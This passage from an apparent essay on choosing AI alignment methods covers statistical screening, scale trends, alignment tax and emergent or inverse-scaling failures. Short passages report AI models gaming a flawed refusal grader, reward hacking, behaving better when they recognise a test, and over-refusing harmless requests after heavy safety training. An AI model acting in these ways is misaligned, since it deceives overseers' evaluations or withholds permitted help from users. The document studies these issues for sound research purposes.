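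| Useless methods tested | Expected best, in standard deviations | Approximation | Expected best with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.1 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 3.5 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 3.17 | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.5 points |

The expected best score grows slowly with the number of methods but in direct proportion to the noise. Testing 1,000 methods instead of 150 adds 1.2 points, while doubling the noise would add 5.3. A team worried about false winners therefore gains more from reducing noise than from testing fewer methods, although halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

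### The arithmetic of a screen

Now suppose 10 of the 150 methods are useful, each with a true gain of 5 points. The noise is still 2 points, and the team keeps every method that scores at least 3.3 points above the baseline. About 5% of useless methods pass by luck (the false-positive rate), and about 80% of useful ones pass (the power of the test). So the team keeps 8 useful methods and 7 of the 140 useless ones. Nearly half the winners are false, even though only one useless method in 20 passes, because useless methods outnumber useful ones by 14 to 1.

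A second, independent test of the 15 winners removes most of the false ones.

| Stage | Tests run | Useful methods left | Useless methods left | Useless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 0 | 10 | 140 | 93% |
| After the first test | 150 | 8 | 7 | 47% |
| After the second test | 15 | 6.4 | 0.35 | 5% |

The second round adds only a tenth to the number of tests, but it discards another 1.6 useful methods. The team has then lost 3.6 of the original 10 and cannot tell which ones. A failed test is weak evidence that a method is useless. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) states in its advice on reporting results that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence.

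A single test would need a higher bar, about 5.6 points, to let through as few useless methods as the two tests together, and fewer than four of the ten useful methods would clear it. Testing twice works better because the extra measurements go to the few methods that have already shown some promise.

The second test needs new training runs, because scoring the same trained models again would keep any luck from the original training. The new runs can use a different model size. A useless method that got lucky at 134 million parameters is no more likely than any other useless method to do well at a billion, so the larger run filters out false winners just as a repeat would, and it also provides some evidence about transfer. Larger runs take more compute, though. If one fine-tuning run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as eight at 134 million, 15 retests with one run each take as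 much as 120 small runs.

Retesting at another size also makes failures harder to interpret, because a method that fails the retest may never have worked, or may work only on small models. This difference matters a great deal for understanding the method, but hardly at all for choosing what to use on a large target model. A method that helps only larger models will probably fail the first test and never be retested.

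### When the retest repeats the mistake

The table assumes that the two tests go wrong independently. That is reasonable for random variation between training runs, but not for a flaw in the benchmark. For example, if an automatic grader counts any answer beginning with an apology as a refusal, a method that trains the model to apologise and then give the harmful answer will score well at 134 million parameters, at a billion, and on the target model. Running more seeds would only make the team more confident in the wrong result.

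If two of the seven false winners in the example owe their scores to such a flaw, they will almost certainly pass again. The final list then has about 2.25 useless methods and 6.4 useful ones, so roughly a quarter of it is false instead of a twentieth. To catch them, the team has to change the data as well as the model, and preferably the grader too, because new questions with the old grader would leave this flaw in place. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program changed both the model and the data. They took the best methods that AI agents had found and retested them on a held-out benchmark, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained.

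Flaws of this kind seem to be common in safety benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any of the nine domains, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. About half the problems in the safety tasks concerned grading, including unreliable AI judges. The true rate may well be lower, because only 41 to 58% of the agent's findings on three other benchmarks exactly matched lists of known flaws, though at least one of those lists was incomplete.

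Audits can also be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models and concluded that an audit's findings could come from implementation details that readers can't see. None of their results counted as confirmed under their own six-point check.

The baseline is another source of shared error. A screen usually compares every method with the same baseline, so if the baseline had an unlucky run or poor settings, all the methods look better, and a retest that copies the original baseline will reproduce the apparent gain. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two replication efforts that found problems with baselines. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. They did not see the improvements, because the papers had reported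 scores for the original models that were much too low. McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than conventional numerical methods, and found that 60 had understated how well the conventional methods perform.

### Claimed gains that did not hold up

The most detailed replication concerns mathematics rather than alignment. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published models that other groups had trained to reason better. Such models were often tested on AIME'24, a competition exam with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers, and scores on small exams like this had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points.

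They then averaged ten runs per model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the starting point for many of the published methods, scored 28.7% on AIME'24. Three models called Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several exams, scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7%, none of them a significant improvement. Two other variants did better on AIME'24, but their advantage mostly disappeared on AIME'25, a newer exam of the same kind. More runs on AIME'24 could not have revealed this. Of the variants trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks.

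Reinforcement learning did produce real gains elsewhere. One method raised a model's score on a 500-question mathematics test from 51.7% to 73.5%, far more than noise could explain. That model had not previously had such reasoning training. The false winners appeared mostly where the starting model was already good and the claimed improvements were about as large as the noise.

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated one published model per method many times, which averages out luck in generating answers but not luck in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the effect of luck in training on a safety benchmark. They fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, repeated each run with five seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the resulting models fulfilled. In the most variable case, a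 model trained for four passes through the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher comparing one run with a new safeguard to one run without it could have presented a 9-point gap like this as the safeguard's effect. The fine-tuned models still fulfilled more unsafe requests than the original models in every comparison, because that increase was much larger than the variation between seeds.

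The usual error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, so they leave out the variation between training seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model, results varied between seeds about twice as much as those error bars implied. The spread is sometimes small. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning for programming, reports a standard deviation across three seeds of about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion parameters and at most half a point for models with 32 billion. The methods it compared differed by much more than this in how often their programs ran out of time or memory. A team has to measure the spread in its own setting, because figures from another task can be off by a factor of ten.

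One way to measure chance variation is to put an untrained model through the same procedure. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of models that train on their own answers. The untrained model was tested twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. It appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between the two tests, though the model had not changed. Changing the random seed could also reverse a comparison of methods. In a single run, one form of self-training seemed to destroy fewer existing skills than another, but across seeds its ratio of problems lost to problems gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53. A safety test that was too small also suggested that self-training had made the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests. That drop was spurious, and checking beforehand whether the test was large enough would have cost about two dollars.

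### What each remedy removes

Repeating a run with several seeds averages out luck in training. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference δ between two methods with 80% power takes roughly

15.7 × (σ / δ)²

runs of each method, using the usual two-sided 5% test. With a spread of 5 points, that means 16 runs per method for a true gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. No team can afford this for 150 methods. It might for the last three or four, which is another reason to screen in stages. Extra seeds do nothing about a flawed benchmark.

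A held-out benchmark removes the bias that comes from choosing and measuring with the same questions. Hu and Tang measured how large that bias can get. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. They then tested the results on 600 held-out questions. When a model chose with the same 16 questions throughout, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out score. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, showed the same effect. With 16 questions to choose by, its own scores implied a gain of 18.8 points at sorting bank customers' requests, but the real gain was 1.2 points. These experiments changed instructions and trained no models, but a search over alignment methods also keeps whatever scores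 best.

Even a small held-out set helps. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The set becomes part of the search, and loses this benefit, if a team checks it after every round and continues with whatever scored well on it.

Writing down the method before seeing results prevents uncounted trials. A team that tries five learning rates for each of 20 methods and keeps the best may report 20 trials, but it had 100 chances to get lucky. The choice of checkpoint can have the same effect. In one billion-parameter run that Heineman and colleagues examined, scores on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints, so picking the best one raises the reported score without improving the method. The description therefore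 needs to specify the settings or how they will be tuned, the checkpoint, the score and the number of runs. *Big Claims, Small Margins* adds that the baseline should get the same tuning budget as the new method. In Hu and Tang's early runs with three seeds, the search had seemed to make one model worse at one task. They wrote down their hypotheses and then ran eight new seeds, and the drop did not reappear.

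Shrinkage corrects the size of a winner's apparent gain without any further runs. The team moves each score towards the average of all the methods, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation between scores is noise:

estimated true gain = average + [s² / (s² + σ²)] × (score − average),

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects. To estimate s², the team subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the scores. If 150 methods average zero and their scores have a variance of 5, of which noise accounts for 4, then s² is 1 and the fraction in brackets is 0.2. A winner that scores 6 points has an estimated true gain of 1.2.

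When every method has the same noise, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so it helps a team decide whether the winner is worth a large run, but not which method to run. It also can't correct an error that all the methods share, such as one from an unlucky baseline, because that error shifts the average too. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions, shrinkage removed most of the overstatement on average, but shared error still left individual settings off by −8.5 to +5.8 points.

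Reporting how many methods a team tried lets readers do these calculations, although it does not by itself prevent false winners. A 5-point gain that would be impressive from the only method tested is unremarkable from the best of 150. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also propose reporting performance for each size of search budget. Their procedure freezes a shortlist after the search, then repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, so that the result describes the whole process of searching and choosing. Many papers omit much simpler information. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 articles on benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

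### The case for noisy screening

Demanding stronger evidence before promoting a method did not reliably improve the final results of a search in Hu and Tang's experiments, although they had expected it to. They compared "keep whatever scores higher" with several more cautious rules, including a conventional significance test and a rule that chose a candidate on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. On one task, the significance test ended 7.4 points behind the simple rule for the smaller model and 12.3 points behind for the larger one, because it rejected too many real improvements.

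This is partly because picking a method and estimating its benefit are different tasks. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that a team that picks the best option loses nothing by its choice, however much it overestimates that option's value. If the top-scoring method really is the best of the 150, it is still the right choice even if its true gain is 2 points and not the estimated 6. The overestimate does harm when the team uses it to decide whether any of the methods is worth a large run.

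A lenient first test makes more sense when retests take little compute. Suppose the team in the earlier example lowers its bar from 3.3 points to 1.7, so that 20% of useless methods and about 95% of useful ones pass. The second test then receives 9.5 useful and 28 useless methods. If it keeps the original bar, 7.6 useful methods and 1.4 useless ones survive. Compared with using the original bar for both tests, this yields 1.2 more useful methods and one more false one, and requires about 22 more retests. Those retests are worth running if each takes an hour on one processor, but probably not if each requires pretraining a billion-parameter model.

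Accepting false leads in the early runs also depends on somebody eventually discarding them. If a false winner survives to the end, people will rely on a safeguard that does not work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues that safety results should remain provisional until other teams have tried to break them. That standard would be far too demanding for the first 150 small runs, but it is reasonable for the method that ends up in a deployed model.

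## Choosing methods by how their benefit changes with scale

Small runs only measure how well a method works on small models, even when a team repeats them carefully. To choose a method for a larger target model, the team can look at the scale trend, or how each method's benefit over a baseline changes as models grow, and favour methods whose benefit rises.

The main reason to use this strategy is that a developer who picks a method today will use it on the models of the next few years, which will probably be larger. If a method's gain halves with every tenfold increase in size, most of the work that went into it is wasted by the time anyone needs it. A small gain that grows with size is worth more. The strategy also helps rule out chance results, because a gain that comes from one model's seed or settings is unlikely to recur at four different sizes.

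Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made the best-known version of the timing argument, applied to AI research in general. He wrote that most researchers work as if their compute were constant, in which case building in human knowledge of the task would be one of the few ways to do better. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and soon after a typical research project ends, far more of it is available, so methods that can use the extra compute win. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

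According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helped in the short term, but its benefit then levelled off and it even held back further progress. Anyone who compared the methods early would therefore have chosen the one that later fell behind. A few months before his essay, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made a similar argument in alignment research. It argued that imitating people was unlikely to remain competitive, because even a perfect imitator can only do as well as the person it copies.

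Sutton's history is a weaker guide to alignment than to chess. He chose fields where the outcome was already known, and he did not count the general methods that failed despite plenty of compute. More search reliably helps in chess because the rules define winning, but optimizing harder for a reward model's score can produce worse answers, as the early summarization experiments showed. He also favours two broad classes of method, search and learning. Most alignment methods already belong to the second, so a team choosing between two of them needs measurements.

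### Fitting a line to the benefit

At each size, the team trains one model with the method and one without, giving both the same amount of tuning, and subtracts the baseline's score. It then fits a line to the differences:

benefit = a + b × log₁₀(size).

If size is in billions of parameters, a is the benefit at one billion and b is the change in benefit with each tenfold increase in size. The team compares both the slopes b and the benefits the lines predict for the target model, because a method with a steeper slope may still have a smaller benefit there if its line starts low enough.

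Suppose method A gains 6 − 2x percentage points and method B gains 1 + 2x, where x is the number of tenfold increases in model size above one billion parameters.

| Model size | x | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | −1 | 8 | −1 |
| 0.32 billion | −0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 18 billion | 1.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Anyone screening methods at a billion parameters or below would choose A, and B makes the smallest model worse. The lines cross where 6 − 2x = 1 + 2x, which gives x = 1.25, or about 18 billion parameters. At 100 billion parameters, B is 3 points ahead.

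The team doesn't know these lines and has to estimate them from noisy results. Suppose it tests both methods at the three smallest sizes, and each measured benefit has a standard error of 1 point. The variance of a fitted line at x is

σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)² / S],

where n is the number of sizes, x̄ is their average position and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Here n is 3, x̄ is −0.5 and S is 0.5, so at x = 2 the variance is 1/3 + 6.25/0.5, or about 12.8. The difference between two such lines has twice that variance, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. The predicted lead is only 3 points, so in more than a quarter of such experiments the fitted lines would favour A at 100 billion parameters. The same data put A's 5-point lead at one billion almost beyond doubt, with a standard error of 1.3.

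Nearly all the uncertainty comes from extending the lines over two tenfold steps when the data cover only one. Measuring each method once at 10 billion parameters would reduce the standard error at 100 billion to about 2 points. All of this assumes the true trend is straight. Curves fitted to pretraining loss diverged beyond the range of their data, even though the team had tuned its small models thoroughly.

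A cruder rule is to keep every method whose benefit rises at each step. If a method has no true trend, its k measured gains are equally likely to fall in any order, so the probability that they rise at every step is 1/k!. With four sizes that is 1 in 24, and about 6 of 150 useless methods pass. With three sizes 25 would pass, and with five about one. The rule also often rejects methods that do improve. With a fourth size added at 3.2 billion parameters, B's true benefit would rise by 1 point from each size to the next. With 1 point of noise, any two neighbouring results would be in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, so B would fail the four-size check more often than it passed.

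The 1/k! calculation also assumes that errors at different sizes are unrelated and equally large, and a shared baseline can violate that assumption. If the baseline for the largest model is so badly tuned that every method's benefit appears largest at that size, a useless method passes if its other three results fall into order by chance. About 25 of the 150 useless methods would then pass.

### Preference models against imitation

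Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran an early comparison of alignment methods across sizes at the AI company Anthropic. They used seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the one before. They compared two ways of teaching a model to tell good answers from bad ones. In imitation learning, the model trains only on the good answers, and the researchers then rank new answers by how probable the model finds them. In preference modelling, the model trains as a reward model does, on pairs of answers, and gives each answer a score r. Training minimizes

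log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)),

which is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the good answer pulls ahead.

The result depended on the task. In three of the nine tasks, answers were better or worse by degrees: choosing the better summary, the most sensible continuation of a story, or the more pleasant of two situations. Preference modelling was much more accurate than imitation on these, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. The other six tasks had right and wrong answers, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. On those, the two methods performed about equally well and improved at about the same rate. Askell and colleagues thought the difference made sense because an imitator has to learn either from the best examples, which are few, or from many mediocre ones, while a preference model can learn from the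 contrast between them.

How a method's benefit changes with scale therefore depends on the kind of task. These experiments tested how well models judge answers, not how a model trained against those judges would behave.

Later studies trained models to give better answers themselves. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared imitation with several preference methods on mathematics problems, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of the preference methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

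| Model size | Correct after imitation | Correct after DPO | Benefit of DPO over imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 49.1% | −5.3 points |
| 3 billion | 18.0% | 16.0% | −2.0 points |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 83.9% | +7.5 points |

A team that stopped testing at 3 billion parameters would have chosen imitation. SimPO, another preference method, rose even more. At 1.5 billion parameters it scored 38.7%, the lowest of the five methods that learn from a fixed set of answers. Between 3 and 7 billion it gained 78.9 points, which also put it above imitation.

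These results are good evidence that rankings can reverse, but they are poorly suited to fitting a line. The dip at 3 billion parameters came mostly from answers in the wrong format. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the problems right under lenient marking but only 10.7% under strict marking. Much of the jump at 7 billion may therefore come from following the required format rather than from better mathematics. The ranking also changed with the test. On harder problems, still at 1.5 billion parameters, the method that had been first fell to fourth and SimPO rose from last to second.

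Preference training also outperformed imitation at 8 billion parameters, according to figures compiled in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). A Llama-3 model trained by imitation scored 15.2% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. Versions trained with six preference methods scored between 23.6% and 31.5%. The comparison covers only one size, so it can't show whether the lead grows with model size.

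### What alignment training costs in ability

Choosing a method requires weighing its benefit against any damage it does to the model's other abilities. Researchers call this damage the alignment tax, and it too can change with scale.

Askell and colleagues measured how the effect of a very simple method changes with model size. They placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in front of every request as examples of a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. With this prompt, their smaller models wrote fewer correct programs, presumably because they handled the long text poorly, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote more. The prompt also slightly lowered scores on LAMBADA, the word-prediction test, by an amount that barely depended on model size.

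The following year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested full preference training on models of the same seven sizes. In the small models, average accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense fell a lot. In the two largest, it rose when the tests gave no worked examples and stayed about the same when they gave some. The training also made small models worse at programming and large ones better.

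In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warned that naively extrapolating from alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. For example, a team that screened preference training on small models by checking their general abilities would have had reason to drop it, although it soon became a standard method.

The trend may be less steep than it looks in this experiment. Almost all the human judgements were of answers written by 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write differently, so the reward model was scoring text unlike its training data, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this could have contributed to the small models' losses. The format of the multiple-choice questions also helped large models and hurt small ones.

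Another result from Bai and colleagues avoids the first problem because it concerns models that only judge answers. They trained preference models on both helpfulness and harmlessness, then gave harmlessness ten times as much weight. The smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, and the largest model's by 1.5%. Larger models seem better able to learn one goal without losing the other.

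However, a larger model does not remove the alignment tax by itself. OpenAI's InstructGPT was larger than any of Bai and colleagues' models, yet its scores on some public tests fell after preference training. OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the trade-off between safety and capability as the main unresolved challenge in alignment. It reports that a small amount of safety data can improve refusals with little loss of capability, but that too much safety training, or badly calibrated training, makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

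Researchers are still trying to reduce the ability that models lose during alignment. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Bai and colleagues' preference data to compare ways of choosing training examples, and scores each by how much alignment the model gains and how much ability it loses. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Llama-3 scored slightly higher on school mathematics with each of the six preference methods (72.8 to 74.3%) than at baseline (72.1%). But the baseline model had already been through imitation training, so the comparison would miss any ability lost at that stage.

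The tax thus depends on training data and training strength as well as model size. A team that finds a high tax on a small model can't tell from that result alone whether a larger model would avoid it or whether a better data mixture would lower it on the small one.

### Reinforcement-learning recipes that change places

The most careful measurements of crossing curves come from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compares training recipes, which are combinations of a loss function, a batch size and other settings, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained the same 8-billion-parameter model for different lengths of time, so they show the effect of more compute rather than larger models. The experiments also measured reasoning rather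 than alignment, although preference training often uses closely related algorithms.

Every 100 training steps, Khatri and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / [1 + (halfway / compute)^steepness].

The ceiling is the score the recipe would approach with unlimited compute, and "halfway" is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain. A recipe that reaches its halfway point early looks good in a short test, whatever its ceiling. Putting the published constants into this formula gives the last two columns below.

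| Recipe | Halfway point (processor-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling | Share of total gain by 10,000 hours | By 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 93% | over 99% |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 44% | 98% |
| Larger batches (2,048 answers instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 46% | 98% |

At 10,000 hours the standard recipe has nearly finished improving, while the other two, which start more slowly but end higher, are not yet halfway. Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times and concluded that estimated ceilings can be off by about 2 points, so the 3.5-point advantage is probably real but not enormous. With smaller batches, results on outside tests stopped improving while the main score, measured on held-out problems, was still going up.

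Short tests can also miss instability. Khatri and colleagues compared their recipe with several published ones, including the one DeepSeek used for its reasoning model. Their run of the DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 hours, when too many answers were hitting the length limit. Most of their tests of single design choices lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 hours, and a comparison of that length would have ended before the problem appeared.

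The benefit of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed this change from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the change still helped a larger model. A team that measures how a method's benefit changes with scale against an outdated baseline may be measuring a gain that other improvements already provide.

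Their predictions were accurate, but most extrapolated only by a factor of two. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. Most of the other tests also predicted the second half of a run from the first. The team in the earlier example has to extrapolate by a factor of 100, from one billion parameters to 100 billion.

Even over a factor of two, the choice of formula mattered a great deal. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, but the scores were levelling off near 65%. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered its estimate to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% on both ranges. The straight line in log₁₀(size) has a similar weakness. It has no ceiling, so it will eventually predict a benefit larger than the test's full scale.

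Khatri and colleagues also tried their recipe on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token. The curve was just as predictable, and its ceiling was higher, at 71%. But one loss function, GSPO, was less stable on Scout. Its runs on the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes collapsed partway, and the researchers could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. On Scout, the collapses persisted however often they restarted. A team that had seen only the smaller model's runs could reasonably have considered the collapses a minor problem.

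### When a rising trend misleads

Larger models are better at almost everything, so results can improve with size even when the method isn't the reason. Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 comparisons to test whether models were helpful, honest and harmless, but did not try to separate these qualities from general ability. Larger models did somewhat better even without an alignment prompt. Subtracting a baseline at each size removes this effect. The prompt's benefit also grew with size, probably because larger models are better at picking up a pattern from examples, and subtracting a baseline does not remove that growth.

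This may not matter to someone choosing a method, since the target model will have the ability that makes the method work. But every method that relies on the same ability will show a rising trend, so the team has to compare these methods with each other as well as with the baseline. A rising trend is also poor evidence that alignment as a whole gets easier with scale. Many researchers who expect alignment to be very hard would also expect larger models to understand better what people want, but they doubt that the models will act on that understanding.

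The stronger base model can also distort the trend in the other direction. Suppose a method halves the rate of harmful answers at every model size, and the baseline rate falls from 40% to 20% to 10% as models grow. The benefit shrinks from 20 to 10 to 5 percentage points, so the method seems to become less effective, even though its relative benefit is constant. A team that ranks methods by slope in percentage points would discard this one, so it should calculate both the absolute and relative trends and decide which matters for the target model.

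Methods that only start to work above a certain model size are a harder problem. Askell and colleagues found one when they trained preference models on millions of public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on 500 pairs. The extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters and did nothing for smaller ones. They found another when they tested the alignment prompt on requests likely to provoke toxic text. The larger reduction in toxicity appeared only at about 12 billion parameters. Anyone who fitted lines to results below a billion parameters would have found a slope near zero for the first method and might well have missed the benefit of the second.

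Screening at a single small size would also discard these methods, so they don't justify returning to it. Some apparent thresholds come from the scoring and disappear with a smoother measure. Bai and colleagues, for instance, attributed several sudden improvements on their tests to the multiple-choice format. But if a small model lacks an ability that the method needs, no score will reveal the benefit. A team then needs a good argument about how the method works to justify a larger run, and it may want to reserve part of its budget for a few such runs.

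The trend may also stop holding once models can recognise a test and behave better during it. The measured benefit could then keep rising while the benefit in ordinary use fell, so the data might not reveal the change. Askell and colleagues shared the concern that aligning extremely capable systems may be a qualitatively different problem, but they argued that researchers will be in the best position to study it once they have aligned current models.

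Testing only the largest available model does not avoid this problem, since that model is the most likely to recognise the test. The problem is a reason to add evidence that is harder for a model to influence, such as measurements of its internal activations or tests it can't distinguish from normal use, but not a reason to prefer methods whose benefit shrinks with size. The problem also weakens the statistical argument for scale trends. Consistent gains at four sizes make a lucky result unlikely, but if all four models are too weak to recognise a test, those gains are little evidence about a model that can.

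## Alignment failures that differ between small and large models

A team can't use a small model to choose between remedies for a failure the model doesn't show. Suppose a large model gives dangerous advice in 40% of test conversations and a small one in 0.1%. A team tests two remedies on the small model, using 500 conversations for each. One remedy halves the failure rate and the other cuts it by 90%. In about three quarters of such experiments, neither treated model would fail, so the remedies would look equally effective. On the large model, the same test would give about 100 failures with one remedy and 20 with the other.

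*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) covers Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that trained repeatedly on their own outputs, with a fixed cue as extra information. On two tests of compliance with harmful requests, the largest model's scores rose by 64% and 65%. The smaller the model, the smaller the increase, and the smallest model ended up less compliant than it started. Part of the difference arises because the smaller models complied more to begin with. Still, an experiment at 0.6 billion parameters could not have shown whether a safeguard prevents this problem, because the problem did not appear at that size.

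One reason to expect more cases like this is that growth in quantity can change how a system behaves. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely. Neural networks did worse than simpler methods while data and compute were scarce, then far outperformed them. Pan and colleagues reported in 2021 that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, sometimes appears abruptly as models grow. If this is common, future models will fail in ways that trends in current models would not predict. Small experiments are still useful because many findings carry over to surprisingly large models, but a team has to check whether its small model has the failure it wants to study.

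That check is hard because a rare failure can look absent. More test conversations would reveal it, and a more sensitive score might too.

### Abrupt changes and the choice of score

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and it could not be predicted from the small models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers.

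Suppose a correct answer has five tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A score that requires the whole answer to be right averages p⁵, while the average number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
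| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

With only 20 test questions, the weakest model in the table would get none right about half the time, and would then seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

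Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps, and later work has found some that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two exam benchmarks by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only once pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random seeds. Their results formed two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where the jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

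Both sides can be right about different tasks, and a team can check fairly easily which case applies. It can rescore the small model's existing outputs with a smoother measure, such as the probability of a harmful answer. If remedies then differ by more than the noise, the small model may be able to rank them. If the score stays flat, the small model probably lacks something the failure requires. The clusters are a reason to train several seeds before concluding this, since a single small model may belong to the group without the behaviour.

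### Failures that grow with size, and some that shrink again

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organisers then repeated the tests on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win because of a quirk in one model family. The models' training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Eleven of the 99 submissions won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize.

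In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models typically copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They attributed the declines on other tasks to models imitating faulty reasoning in the training text, following misleading examples in the prompt, or mistaking an easier task for the real one.

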